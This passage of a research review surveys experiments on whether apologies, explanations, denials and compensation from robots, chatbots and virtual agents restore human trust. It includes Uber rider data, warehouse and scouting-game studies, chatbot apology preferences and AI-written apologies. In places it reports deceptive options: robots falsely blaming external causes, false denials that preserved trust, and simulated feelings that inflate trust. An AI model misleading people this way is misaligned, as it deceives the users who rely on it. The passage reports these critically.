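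Part of this follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a company that is going to improve is late on 10% of later rides, and one that isn't is late on 60%. A customer who was 82% confident of improvement after the first apology should be 43% confident after one more late ride and 11% after two. By then she has learned far more from the rides than from the apologies.

This explains why a third apology might do no good, but not why it should do harm, even when it comes with $5. Halperin and colleagues think customers hear an apology as a promise and hold the company to a higher standard afterwards, so each further failure also breaks a promise. They advise companies to apologise sparingly, and ideally only for failures that are unlikely to happen again soon.

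A chatbot that keeps getting the same sum wrong can apologise three times in a couple of minutes. If its users react as Uber's riders did, it would do better to leave out the third apology and tell them to use a calculator.

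## Whether a robot's apology restores trust

Uber apologised to its riders by email, but someone who works beside a robot hears its apology straight away, often while looking at its mistake. Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis pooled the results of 22 experiments on this kind of trust repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that the experiments had 3,763 participants in total. Each experiment included a no-repair condition, in which the robot made a mistake and then did nothing to win back trust.

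Apologies and explanations restored trust best, but neither worked well. Overall, attempts at repair raised trust by a statistically significant amount, but Esterwood called the increase "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and thinks researchers should try something else.

An analysis of nearly 4,000 people can detect very small differences, so an effect can be statistically significant but still negligible. By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations counts as small. If apologies had an effect of that size, a random person who had heard one would trust the robot more than a random person who hadn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if apologies had no effect.

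The no-repair condition matters because trust may recover without any apology, for example when the robot goes back to working properly. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports results for a robot that failed at two construction tasks and each time showed a sad face and apologised. In the first task, delivering materials, average trust fell by 19.5 points to 57.0 when the robot failed, and rose to 65.6 after the apology. Trust therefore regained 44% of the loss, but these averages don't show how much would have returned if the robot had not apologised.

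### Why single experiments disagree

The evidence looked contradictory before the meta-analysis. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three experiments in which robots' apologies repaired trust, three in which they did not, and one in which they damaged it further.

Chance could produce much of this disagreement. If the true effect of an apology is 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment comparing two groups of 17 people has less than a one in ten chance of finding a significant benefit. The measured difference has to be at least about 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance, so any experiment that finds a significant benefit will overestimate it more than threefold. Several such experiments could easily produce one large, significant effect and several non-significant results, even if every robot's apology worked equally well.

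Real differences between the experiments probably matter too. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists candidates including the timing of the apology, the kind and severity of the mistake, people's attitudes, and how human the robot seems.

*How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (2021) describes an experiment on the last of these. People made 40 investment choices with advice from an AI agent, which at some point let them down and apologised. A human-like agent regained more trust when it blamed itself, and a machine-like agent when it blamed outside causes. An apology that blames something else is close to what Kureha calls an excuse, so the machine-like agent regained more trust when it was less apologetic.

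*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot explained a failure in a navigation task. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it admitted to a problem of integrity. A company that only wanted people to trust its robots would therefore have some reason to make the robots blame external factors, even when these weren't at fault.

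### Regret with and without an explanation

Most apologies combine several elements, so it is hard to tell whether the remorse contributes anything. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, separated expressing regret from explaining the mistake.

The 66 participants, mostly students, played a game resembling a first-person shooter. They were low on ammunition and had to get back to base without meeting enemies. A robot teammate, which an experimenter secretly controlled, gave them spoken advice. Its first advice was correct. Then it said it detected no enemies and told them to keep moving, and they ran into one.

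Shortly afterwards, the robot told every player that its advice had been wrong. Some players also heard an explanation (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon, which had confused the robot), some an apology ("I am really sorry"), and some both. Across all players, average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.06 before the bad advice, 4.01 after it and 4.44 after the robot's message. The table gives the p-value for the final rise in each group. This is the probability of a change at least that large if only chance were at work, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

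| What the robot added to its admission | Players | p-value for the rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0.199 |
| An explanation | 18 | 0.142 |
| "I am really sorry" | 16 | 0.056 |
| Both | 18 | below 0.001 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial to repairing trust, but they also report that, by chance, the players who were about to hear both additions had already lost more trust than those who were about to hear only one. People who give unusually low ratings tend to give more ordinary ones the next time, so some of this group's recovery might have happened anyway. Even after the recovery, these players trusted the robot less than those who had heard only the admission.

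Players also rated how likely they were to follow the robot's next piece of advice. They were less willing after the bad advice, and neither regret nor an explanation made a significant difference. These ratings should be read with some caution, because the paper gives one average as 6.09 on what it describes as a six-point scale. Still, in this experiment, apologising may have changed how players felt about the robot without making them more willing to follow its advice.

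Some players told the researchers that the explanation reassured them, while others became suspicious when they heard how easily the robot could get confused. Their suspicion was reasonable, since an enemy could pick up an ally's weapon again.

Kox and colleagues also cite research in which a robot's apology for a costly mistake failed if it came immediately, and worked only if it came when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot. They think their own results contradict this. But their robot apologised shortly before giving its next piece of advice, when the players were about to decide again whether to trust it.

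*The Robot That Showed Remorse* (Pompe, Velner and Truong, 2022) compared two kinds of apology from Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao first built up trust, then made a speech recognition error. It then apologised with a display of remorse, apologised without one, or did not apologise.

The apology with remorse mostly did best, but the differences were only just statistically significant for people's trusting behaviour and not significant for their beliefs about the robot. This is roughly the opposite of the shooter game, where regret seemed to affect ratings of trust but not willingness to follow advice. Pompe and colleagues' sample was small, and they recommend repeating the experiment and checking how accurately the robot portrayed remorse. That check seems essential, because the experiment can't test whether remorse helps if people don't recognise the display as remorse.

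### Belief that a robot can feel

A display of remorse might work only on people who think the robot can feel remorse. The Michigan researchers tested this with 400 people in the United States, using their simulated warehouse, where a robot fetches boxes for a participant to check. Before the task, participants rated the robot's capacity for experience, such as feeling emotions and pain, and for agency, such as planning.

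The robot fetched the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each error, it apologised, promised to do better, denied the mistake or stayed silent, depending on the group. A fifth group worked with a robot that made no mistakes.

Apologies preserved more trust among people who thought the robot was more capable of experience. Belief in its agency made no detectable difference to how well any of the strategies worked. This makes robot apologies less promising, because experience is the capacity that people resisted attributing to robots in the research Kureha cites.

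The robot's false denials also worked better on people who credited it with feelings, so these people may not have been responding to remorse in particular. They may have been readier to believe whatever the robot told them, and the researchers suggest that it seemed more sincere to them. The experimenters measured this belief in the robot's feelings but did not try to change it, so it is also possible that people who hold it are more forgiving in general.

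Designers could make a robot's apologies more effective by making the robot seem better able to feel. The researchers raise this possibility but warn that it may be deceptive and lead people to trust robots that can't do the job.

### Three mistakes in a row

Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises after repeated mistakes. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that used one of these strategies whenever it made a mistake. After three mistakes, none of the strategies had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

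*When Robots Say No* raises the possibility that the mistakes came too close together for trust to recover. In the experiment with 400 people, the robot fetched only two correct boxes between mistakes. Even so, people who strongly believed that the robot could have experiences kept responding to its apologies and denials after several mistakes.

Full recovery of trust may not have been a good result. A robot that has just failed three times at a simple job deserves less trust than it had at the start, so if an apology restored all of that trust, people would be trusting the robot too much.

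Promising to do better can increase the loss of trust if a robot keeps making mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes research in which people lost more trust in a robot that promised to do better and then failed again than in one that had not responded to its failure at all. This is consistent with Albayram and colleagues' results on broken promises.

Trying to fix a failure seems a safer way for a robot to restore trust than making a promise. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites evidence that people trust a robot more if it tries to put the failure right, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing. People can see and judge the attempt immediately, whereas they have to wait until the robot next does the task to see whether it keeps a promise.

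### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

When a robot picks the wrong box, the mistake is evidence about its skill but not about its priorities. In a review, Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that researchers had not explicitly studied violations of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one teammate to help another. These cases are more relevant to values, because a robot that harms someone by choice has put something else ahead of that person.

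Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared harm by mistake with harm by choice. In a computer game, 44 students carried out two scouting missions in areas that might contain explosives. They followed a partner whose job was to detect any explosives. Half the students followed a four-legged robot, and the other half followed a human soldier.

On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone, and the partner later gave a reason. On one mission, it admitted that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was "too weak to detect the explosive". On the other, it said it had recommended the quickest route because "we had to keep moving". Both times it added "I know this exposed you to danger" but did not say sorry.

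Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from 1 to 5. The averages below combine the robot and the human:

| Reason given | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistake | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistake | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
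| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

If the partner blamed the explosion on a mistake, students soon considered it as well-meaning as they had before. But if it said it had chosen speed over their safety, they considered it even less well-meaning than they had just after the explosion.

Kox and colleagues detected no difference between how harshly students judged the robot's choice and the soldier's, possibly because both were characters on a screen. They had expected students to judge the robot less harshly, because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. These students apparently judged the robot by its priorities, even though, as Kox and colleagues point out, a robot's priorities come from its developers. This robot's priorities also came partly from the mission, since the students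 had been told to search the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible.

The experiment is some of the best evidence that people care about a machine's values as well as its competence, but it is less clear whether this concern affects what they would do. Students liked the partner less when it had endangered them by choice, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

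The study also leaves open whether remorse could repair the damage from a bad choice, because no participant heard a robot say that it had been wrong to put speed first. The partner that chose speed justified its decision. The one that blamed its sensor did admit a failure, and Kox and colleagues think this may have made its explanation work as an apology.

That apology would be harder to make truthfully, because a robot that apologises for putting speed before safety has to rank them differently next time, much as the household robot did when it gave the cat priority. If the robot were apologising for a weak sensor, it could keep its word once somebody fitted a better sensor.

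Another oddity is that students rated the partner's ability higher after learning that its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive, although they were about to follow the same sensor through the rest of the mission. Some of them judged the partner separately from its equipment, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The ratings may also have risen because the students had walked on for a while without another explosion. Honestly explaining the defect may itself have made them more confident in the partner, but every group received an explanation, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

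### Cheating and compensation

In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a thesis on trust repair, people played cooperative games with Pepper, a humanoid robot that either played badly or cheated. Cheating damaged their trust in its morals more than bad play did, while bad play did more damage to their trust in its performance. After either kind of failure, people felt more uncomfortable if Pepper denied it than if it apologised or offered compensation.

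Researchers disagree about whether an apology is the best response to a breach of integrity. Kox and colleagues (2025) cite some experiments in which denials worked better after integrity violations and apologies worked better after failures of ability, and another experiment that found the reverse. An apology could backfire because it confirms that the robot cheated, while a denial leaves room for doubt. But if the robot did cheat, a denial keeps people's trust only by misleading them.

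Compensation may restore trust better than an apology. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let people down, either morally or through poor performance. It then apologised, denied the failure, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation was the most effective response: it increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and made them less uncomfortable.

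This fits the results from Uber and Via, whose customers responded better to $5 than to most apologies. It is also easier to explain than an effect of remorse, because compensation undoes some of the harm. That gives people a reason to prefer a robot that offers compensation, even if they are sure the robot feels nothing.

### Questionnaires, short games and real reliance

Most of these results come from questionnaires, which may be a poor guide to what people do. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports both questionnaire answers and behaviour in a game with a robot. In the game, people trusted the robot more when it had a state-of-the-art synthetic voice than when it had its default one, but their questionnaire answers indicated the opposite. This finding is about voices, but questionnaires might also be misleading about the effect of apologies.

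The failures were also mild. In the warehouse, participants lost a point for a wrong box only if they approved it. The enemy in the shooter game could not kill anyone. *Robot Broken Promise?*, by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, was an online study of apologies with added promises or warnings, in which the robot's repeated failure was that its words didn't match its body language. People may forgive such failures easily, or not care enough for an apology to matter. Someone whose care robot has dropped them might react very differently.

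The experiments were also short. The scouting missions took about 12 minutes each, and the online warehouse experiment took 15 to 25 minutes. The harm from Uber's apologies without coupons took weeks to show, so a robot experiment that ends within an hour could not detect such a change. Harland and colleagues also call for more attention to long-term outcomes.

A longer experiment would still need a better definition of success. Researchers usually count a repair as successful if trust goes up, even if the robot is not trustworthy. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, argues that the aim should be calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the machine is. People who trust a useful machine too little may switch it off. Trusting a machine too much can be fatal, and Kox gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian while its backup operator was streaming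 a television show.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets 30 in every 100 boxes wrong, and its human partner accepts half of all boxes without checking them. On average, 15 wrong boxes per 100 get through. If the robot apologises and its partner then accepts 70% of boxes unchecked, 21 wrong boxes get through if the robot's error rate is unchanged, or 7 if it has fallen to 10 in 100. A questionnaire that the partner filled in straight after the apology would give the same result in both cases.

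## How people judge apologies from chatbots

A chatbot's apology is usually only text, so researchers can change its wording and keep everything else the same. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of chatbot apologies to 162 people recruited online and asked which apology in each pair they preferred. Team members Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue elsewhere that chatbots cannot apologise, but the experiment only required words that would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely.

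### Three errors and three apologies

Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking. In another, it referred her to an article on mindfulness and productivity, which she found did not exist. In the third, Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy, and said she was interested in something like engineering.

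Participants then chose between two replies. The rote reply was just "I'm sorry" and a correction. The explanatory reply added a cause, and the empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and added the harm to Alice:

| Error | Explanatory apology | Empathic apology |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | It "didn't account for the time zone difference" | The mix-up "might have caused some confusion and inconvenience" |
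| Invented reference | It generates replies from patterns in its training data, without checking them | Bad references can cause frustration, wasted time and doubts about academic honesty |
| Gender bias | Its assumption that a woman would want to teach matched stereotypes in its training data | Biased recommendations "can limit people's choice in unfair ways" |

Each person compared every pair of apologies for every error. Ashktorab and colleagues analysed 1,326 choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each apology a score. The chance that people choose one apology over another is the first apology's score divided by the sum of both scores. With scores of 3 and 2, people should choose the first 60% of the time.

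| Error | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All |
| Invented reference | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over both of the others |

The percentages that Ashktorab and colleagues give for participants' reasons imply that the explanatory apology accounted for about 40% of all choices, the empathic one 32% and the rote one 28%. Each would have received 33% if people had no preference, so the differences are modest. Participants still chose the rote apology in about two in five of the comparisons that included it, and 61% of those who chose it liked it for being short and direct.

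About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Copilot had no record of its advice, so it could not honestly have explained the $130 loss.

### Why empathy won only for gender bias

In the bias conversation, some participants took the explanation as an excuse, thinking the chatbot was justifying its sexism or blaming its training data. Knowing where a stereotype came from doesn't make it any fairer, whereas knowing about an innocent time zone mistake helps Alice check her next booking.

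The empathic apology for bias also came close to admitting a wrong, because it called the recommendation unfair. In the other two conversations, the empathic apology only pointed out inconveniences that Alice had presumably noticed already.

But the result may also depend on the exact wording, since Ashktorab and colleagues tested only one version of each type of apology for each error. The explanatory apology for bias repeated the stereotype about women and teaching, which probably counted against it. An apology that explained the cause and also called the suggestion unfair might have done better than both.

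Participants disagreed about how much there was to apologise for. In their comments on the bias, 40% described it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. One person thought Alice was "overly sensitive", while another saw "pretty blatant sexism".

It is less clear why participants had no clear favourite among the apologies for the invented reference. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have no familiar model for this kind of mistake. A person who invents a source is usually lying, and habitual liars tend to deny it when caught, whereas a chatbot apologises at once. The chatbot's explanation may also have been too general to reassure anyone. If a chatbot invents references because it doesn't check what it generates, the next reference could be invented too.

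### Preference is not trust

In this experiment, though, the next reference was real, and the chatbot's correction was right in every conversation, which isn't guaranteed for real users. Alice always replied "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!", whichever apology the participant had picked.

Between people, putting things right seems to matter more than apologising. Szanton (2025) found that apology and reparation each improved people's view of a wrongdoer's response, but reparation had the stronger effect. In some cases an apology added nothing once there was reparation. Repair also helped in an experiment with machines. In *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, Cuadra, Li and colleagues tested 101 people with an Amazon Alexa that made mistakes, such as playing heavy metal when someone asked for relaxing music, and found that it helped if Alexa corrected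 itself. Ashktorab's participants may therefore have been choosing between wordings after the chatbot had already done the most important part, the repair.

Ashktorab and colleagues asked about trust only once for each kind of error. People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after a wrong booking time than after a biased suggestion or an invented reference. Because the question was about the mistake, the answers can't show whether any of the apologies made people trust the chatbot more.

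The experiment also had no version in which the chatbot corrected itself without apologising. Some participants complained of unnecessary detail, so a bare correction might have done quite well.

### Taking the blame or passing it on

*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) included a version without an apology. The 37 participants, whose average age was 22, bought items from a list with the help of five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant misunderstood a word with two meanings, such as "bow" (for hair or for archery), and got it right on the second attempt.

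One assistant said only "Let's try that again". The other four also apologised, either seriously or with a joke about how agents "understand ones and zeros better" or about engineers working behind the assistant's back. Two of them took the blame ("I confused the items"), and two said that the engineering team "must have made an error" in the previous night's update. Participants then rated how likeable each assistant was on a scale from 1 to 5:

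| Response to the mistake | Average likeability |
|---|---|
| Serious apology, taking the blame | 4.26 |
| No apology | 3.81 |
| Joking apology, taking the blame | 3.68 |
| Serious apology, blaming the engineers | 3.60 |
| Joking apology, blaming the engineers | 3.49 |

The serious apology that took the blame did significantly better than everything else in this table, but likeability was the only measure on which it significantly beat no apology. Mahmood and colleagues also measured how satisfied people were with the recovery, how intelligent the assistant seemed, and whether people would use it again. The only significant difference on this last measure was that people were more willing to reuse the assistant that had not apologised (3.81) than the one that seriously apologised and blamed the engineers (3.24).

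This is a small study, and an assistant that orders the wrong bow does little harm, so people might react differently to a more serious mistake.

People dislike chatbots that shift blame, even though many believe humans are responsible for what chatbots do. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked how much chatbots control and are responsible for their actions, 31% of participants pointed to the humans who make or use them. One wrote that "The humans behind the AI are responsible." People liked Mahmood's blame-shifting assistants less for saying something similar.

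The problem may have been that the assistants sounded as if they were guessing. They could not have known that an update had caused the mistake, and their use of "must have" showed this. An assistant can admit that it picked the wrong item and still tell the customer which company will refund her, and both statements would be accurate.

### Why wording matters if nobody is sorry

When Ashktorab's participants commented on whether chatbots have minds, 66% stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions, consciousness or agency, and only 3% described them as human-like. Yet when a chatbot had stereotyped Alice, the same group preferred an apology that said "I'm so sorry" and showed some concern for her. Those who rejected an empathic apology cited simulated or false emotions only about 2% of the time.

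People who credited chatbots with less agency were even more likely to choose the empathic apology. Each point lower on a seven-point scale raised the odds by about 16%. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that an apology's empathy may make up for the agency these people think chatbots lack. However, they tested many traits against three kinds of apology, and a result this weak (p = 0.024) could easily be due to chance.

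Habit is one explanation for the apparent contradiction. People learn to respond to apologies long before they meet a chatbot, and may respond to a chatbot's apology in the same way without thinking about what the chatbot is. *Exploring the mechanism of sustained consumer trust in AI chatbots* (Gu, Zhang and Zeng, 2024) combines this idea with attribution theory, which concerns whom people blame, to model how consumers' trust survives a chatbot's failures. In Ashktorab's experiment, people who enjoyed small talk with chatbots chose empathic apologies more often, as the habit explanation would predict.

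But people who enjoy small talk may differ from others in many ways. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Utz (2026) surveyed users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people. At any one time, those who saw the AI more as a social actor than as a tool also found it more credible, partly because they enjoyed it more and thought it more intelligent. Changes in the same people over time did not support this chain of effects.

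Another explanation is politeness. In its design guidance for voice assistants, Google accepts "sorry" as a social filler, as in "Sorry, for how many people?", where removing the word would not change the meaning. It also advises designers to offer solutions instead of apologies. If apologies were only polite, a short one should usually be enough, as it was for many of Ashktorab's participants. But politeness doesn't explain why people preferred hearing about the time zone to a plain "I'm sorry".

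People may also value the information in an apology. This explains the time zone result best and may explain part of the bias result. A chatbot that calls its own suggestion unfair has at least identified what was wrong, which is useful to know before asking it for more career advice. But the information is useful only if it is true, and a chatbot can give a plausible cause without having found the real one. Ashktorab and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, and participants had no way to check them.

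The fact that both apologies always came from the same chatbot explains much of the contradiction. Participants were comparing two texts, and could choose the better one whether or not they believed the chatbot felt remorse.

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Cameron and Wenger describe a study in which people rated empathetic replies from AI more highly than replies from humans and said the AI's replies made them feel more heard and cared for, but still preferred to receive empathy from a human when given the choice. Similarly, Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI's advantage in building closeness appeared only when people thought a human had written the text.

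People will probably also accept only a limited amount of emotion from a machine. Gong (2024) found that chatbots recovered best from service failures when they expressed moderate emotion, while very weak or very strong emotion could backfire. Seitz, who studied healthcare chatbots, argues that their claims to have feelings may seem inauthentic and that practical help may suit them better. A few of Ashktorab's participants likewise found the empathic apologies grovelling or patronising.

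### Apologies that people write with AI

When a person uses a chatbot to write an apology, the reader wants to know whether that person is really sorry. Cao and Li studied this in two preregistered experiments, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* on 8 October 2026. Lee (2026) describes both experiments in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on why AI-written apologies seem less sincere.

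In the first experiment, 546 people, mostly Chinese students, played an instructor who receives an apology from a student. In the second, 561 people played a teacher who receives a letter of thanks. Each message carried a clear sign that AI had been involved, an ambiguous sign or none. Signs of AI made both kinds of message seem less sincere, and clear signs did so more than ambiguous ones. After setting aside other factors in the analysis, the signs accounted for about 14% of the variation in perceived sincerity for apologies and 9% for thanks. By the usual conventions, 6% is a medium effect and 14% a large one.

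Suspicion also carried over to a second message that showed no sign of AI. Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about people using AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of this message, and the more they suspected it, the less sincere they thought it was. Cao and Li call this a sequential replicant effect. The name comes from *AI-Mediated Communication*, a paper on Airbnb profiles, which found that people mistrusted hosts whose profiles seemed AI-written only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

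People seem rarely to suspect that AI wrote a message unless something prompts them to. The University of Michigan describes two experiments in which Molnar and Zhu showed AI-generated messages, including an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people. Those who knew that AI had written a message thought worse of the sender, but most of those who didn't know never considered the possibility. A sender who doesn't disclose AI use may therefore escape any penalty, but risks being exposed. Lee cites 13 experiments on AI use at work in which trust fell when people admitted to using AI, and fell furthest when somebody else exposed them.

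Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, found that people treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence about the sender's character. A thoughtful apology normally suggests a thoughtful person, but much less so if a chatbot may have written it. Readers can therefore think less of an AI-labelled apology without thinking the sender is cold. Dunn (2026), in *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, reports that people question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages more often than negative ones. Weaker evidence alone doesn't explain this difference, because an AI label should also make a nasty message weaker evidence about its sender. Readers may reason that people have more to gain by faking kindness than by faking hostility.

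People's judgements also depend on how much of the work the sender hands over to AI. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* reports three studies of a conflict between colleagues. Using AI tools made an apology seem less authentic and made people less willing to forgive, and admitting their use did not help. But using only one of the three available tools did not make the apology seem less authentic.

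Philosophers disagree about whether readers are right to think less of apologies written with a chatbot. One view is that some things we do for a partner are valuable partly because we do them ourselves, and that apologizing is probably one of them. If a chatbot decided what to regret and how to say it, the partner hasn't quite received what they wanted, even if the apology is well written. The reply is that some people are sorry but bad with words. Someone who knows exactly what he did wrong, and asks a chatbot only to help him say it clearly, has still done the most important part himself.

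Customers rarely suppose that the chief executive wrote a company's apology email, so companies have less personal authorship to lose, but customers still care who wrote it. In an experiment with 464 people, *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, apologies credited to AI seemed less sincere and provoked more negative emotions than those credited to humans. The advantage of apologies credited to humans was greater when the tone was warm. *When customers know it's AI* warns that a moving apology can damage trust if customers later learn that AI generated it. A company that lets its chatbot apologise warmly would be wise to tell customers at the start that they are talking to a machine.

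## Whether displays of regret make people cooperate, help and forgive

A repeated prisoner's dilemma measures how people act, not just which chatbot apology they prefer, because they must decide every round whether to cooperate with a partner who may have just defected. Researchers at the University of Southern California have used the game to test how a machine's facial expressions affect cooperation, beyond the effect of its moves. People play against virtual agents (animated characters on a screen) that choose their moves by the same rule but show different emotions.

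In an early experiment, de Melo, Zheng and Gratch (*Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents*, 2009) had 28 people play 25 rounds against each of two agents. One kept a neutral face. The other looked grateful when both players cooperated, and angry, reproachful or distressed when the player defected. If it defected against a player who had cooperated, it looked remorseful and blushed. Both agents made the same random moves for five rounds and then played tit-for-tat, repeating the player's previous move.

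On average, people cooperated with the expressive agent in 16.6 rounds and with the neutral one in 12.9. They found the expressive agent more human-like but did not rate it as significantly more considerate of their welfare, which is what remorse is supposed to convey. The experiment can't show how much the remorse contributed, because the expressive agent also displayed gratitude and anger. The neutral agent's blank face may also have put some people off.

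### The order of play

*Reverse Appraisal* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011), by the same group, compared three agents. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other got 2. More points meant a better chance of winning $100.

The "cooperative" agent smiled when both players cooperated, and the "competitive" agent smiled when it had exploited the player. Both looked angry when the player exploited them. A third agent showed no emotion. All three played a fixed sequence of five moves and then tit-for-tat. Each person played 25 rounds against one agent and then 25 against another:

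| Order of play | Players | Cooperation in first game | Cooperation in second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, then blank | 13 | 24% | 21% |
| Blank, then cooperative | 25 | 26% | 39% |
| Competitive, then blank | 19 | 22% | 25% |
| Blank, then competitive | 11 | 20% | 25% |
| Cooperative, then competitive | 14 | 37% | 49% |
| Competitive, then cooperative | 20 | 32% | 44% |

Across both orders of play, people cooperated significantly more with the cooperative agent than with the blank one (34% against 24%). The competitive agent did no better or worse than the blank one. People who had played the competitive agent first then cooperated significantly more with the cooperative agent. De Melo and colleagues compare this to the good cop getting results because the bad cop went first.

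Learning could also explain the last two rows. Cooperation rose by 12 percentage points between the first game and the second in both orders, so people may just have learned that cooperating earns more points. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 5 points a round and steady defection earns 4.

Learning can't fully explain why people cooperated more with the cooperative agent than with the blank-faced one, because cooperation rose when the cooperative agent came second but fell slightly when the blank one did. In their first 25 rounds, however, when participants had no other agent to compare it with, they cooperated no more with the cooperative agent than with the blank one (24% against 26%). The advantage may therefore not carry over to places such as hospitals, where few people who meet a robot will have just dealt with an expressionless one.

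None of these agents showed regret. A well-timed smile and some anger were apparently enough to produce the effect, which makes it harder to attribute the similar result from 2009 to remorse.

### What the agent seems to regret

According to appraisal theories in psychology, an emotion arises from how someone judges an event against their goals. They judge whether the event is desirable, who is responsible for it and whether they can control it. De Melo's group propose that observers work backwards from the emotion to the goals, and call this "reverse appraisal". For example, an opponent that smiles after you have both cooperated presumably wanted cooperation, while one that smiles after exploiting you presumably wanted to beat you.

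Regret is a good test of this idea because its meaning depends so much on what comes before it. In a further experiment, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *Agent or Avatar?*, gave two opponents the same two expressions but at opposite moments:

| Outcome of the round | Cooperative opponent | Competitive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Joy | Regret |
| The opponent exploits the player | Regret | Joy |

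An opponent that shows regret after exploiting the player acknowledges a wrong, but regret after mutual cooperation suggests that the opponent wishes it had defected and taken more at the player's expense. Only the first kind of regret could be remorse, because it is about harm to the player.

People cooperated more with the opponent that regretted exploiting them than with the one that regretted cooperating. The cooperation rates were 73% and 55% when people believed a human controlled the opponent, and 64% and 54% when they believed it was a computer program. The second difference was not statistically significant. The opponents also differed in when they showed joy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of regret from the effect of joy.

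The 2011 experiments give some direct evidence that people reason backwards in this way. Players rated how likely the cooperative agent was to cooperate in the next round at 4.8 out of 7 after it smiled and 2.4 after it looked angry. But they rated the blank-faced agent 4.3 and 2.6 after the same two outcomes, so they probably based their ratings mostly on the moves.

The face may not be necessary. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2012), in *The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals*, report that their group obtained the same effects when agents gave their appraisals in writing, for example "I really don't like this outcome and I blame you for it." A chatbot could do this too if it made clear which outcome it regretted.

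In the tit-for-tat games, the opponent always cooperated in the round after it exploited a cooperating person, whether it had looked sorry or delighted, so the regretful face was not good evidence of what it would do next. People who trusted that face did well because the tit-for-tat rule was already cooperative.

### Guilt when nobody has done anything wrong

The 2012 paper also tested guilt in a negotiation. In this experiment, 204 people recruited online imagined selling mobile phones to a virtual agent called David. Everyone made the same ambitious opening offer, worth 655 of a possible 760 points to the seller, and watched a video of David's reaction. They then chose a counteroffer and rated how cooperative he was from 1 to 7:

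| David's face | Average concession, in points | How cooperative he seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 52 | 5.7 |
| Sadness | 77 | 4.2 |
| Neutral | 97 | 4.8 |
| Guilt | 126 | 3.9 |
| Anger | 138 | 3.3 |

People conceded more when David looked guilty than when he looked joyful, although the difference just missed statistical significance. Earlier research had found that people concede less to a guilty human negotiator, apparently because they think the negotiator wants to make amends. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people took David's guilt as a plea for help because he had not yet done anything to feel guilty about.

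If so, sadness should also have worked as a plea for help, but people conceded slightly less to David when he looked sad than when he looked neutral. Another problem is that people saw more sadness than guilt in the guilty face (4.5 against 3.8 out of 7). They also thought that David blamed them more than himself (4.9 against 3.3), so a machine that apologises with this expression risks seeming to accuse them.

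People only imagined negotiating with David, and they might have been less generous if real money had been at stake. He got larger concessions when he looked guilty, but people also considered him less cooperative than when he looked neutral.

### Whether it matters that the opponent is a machine

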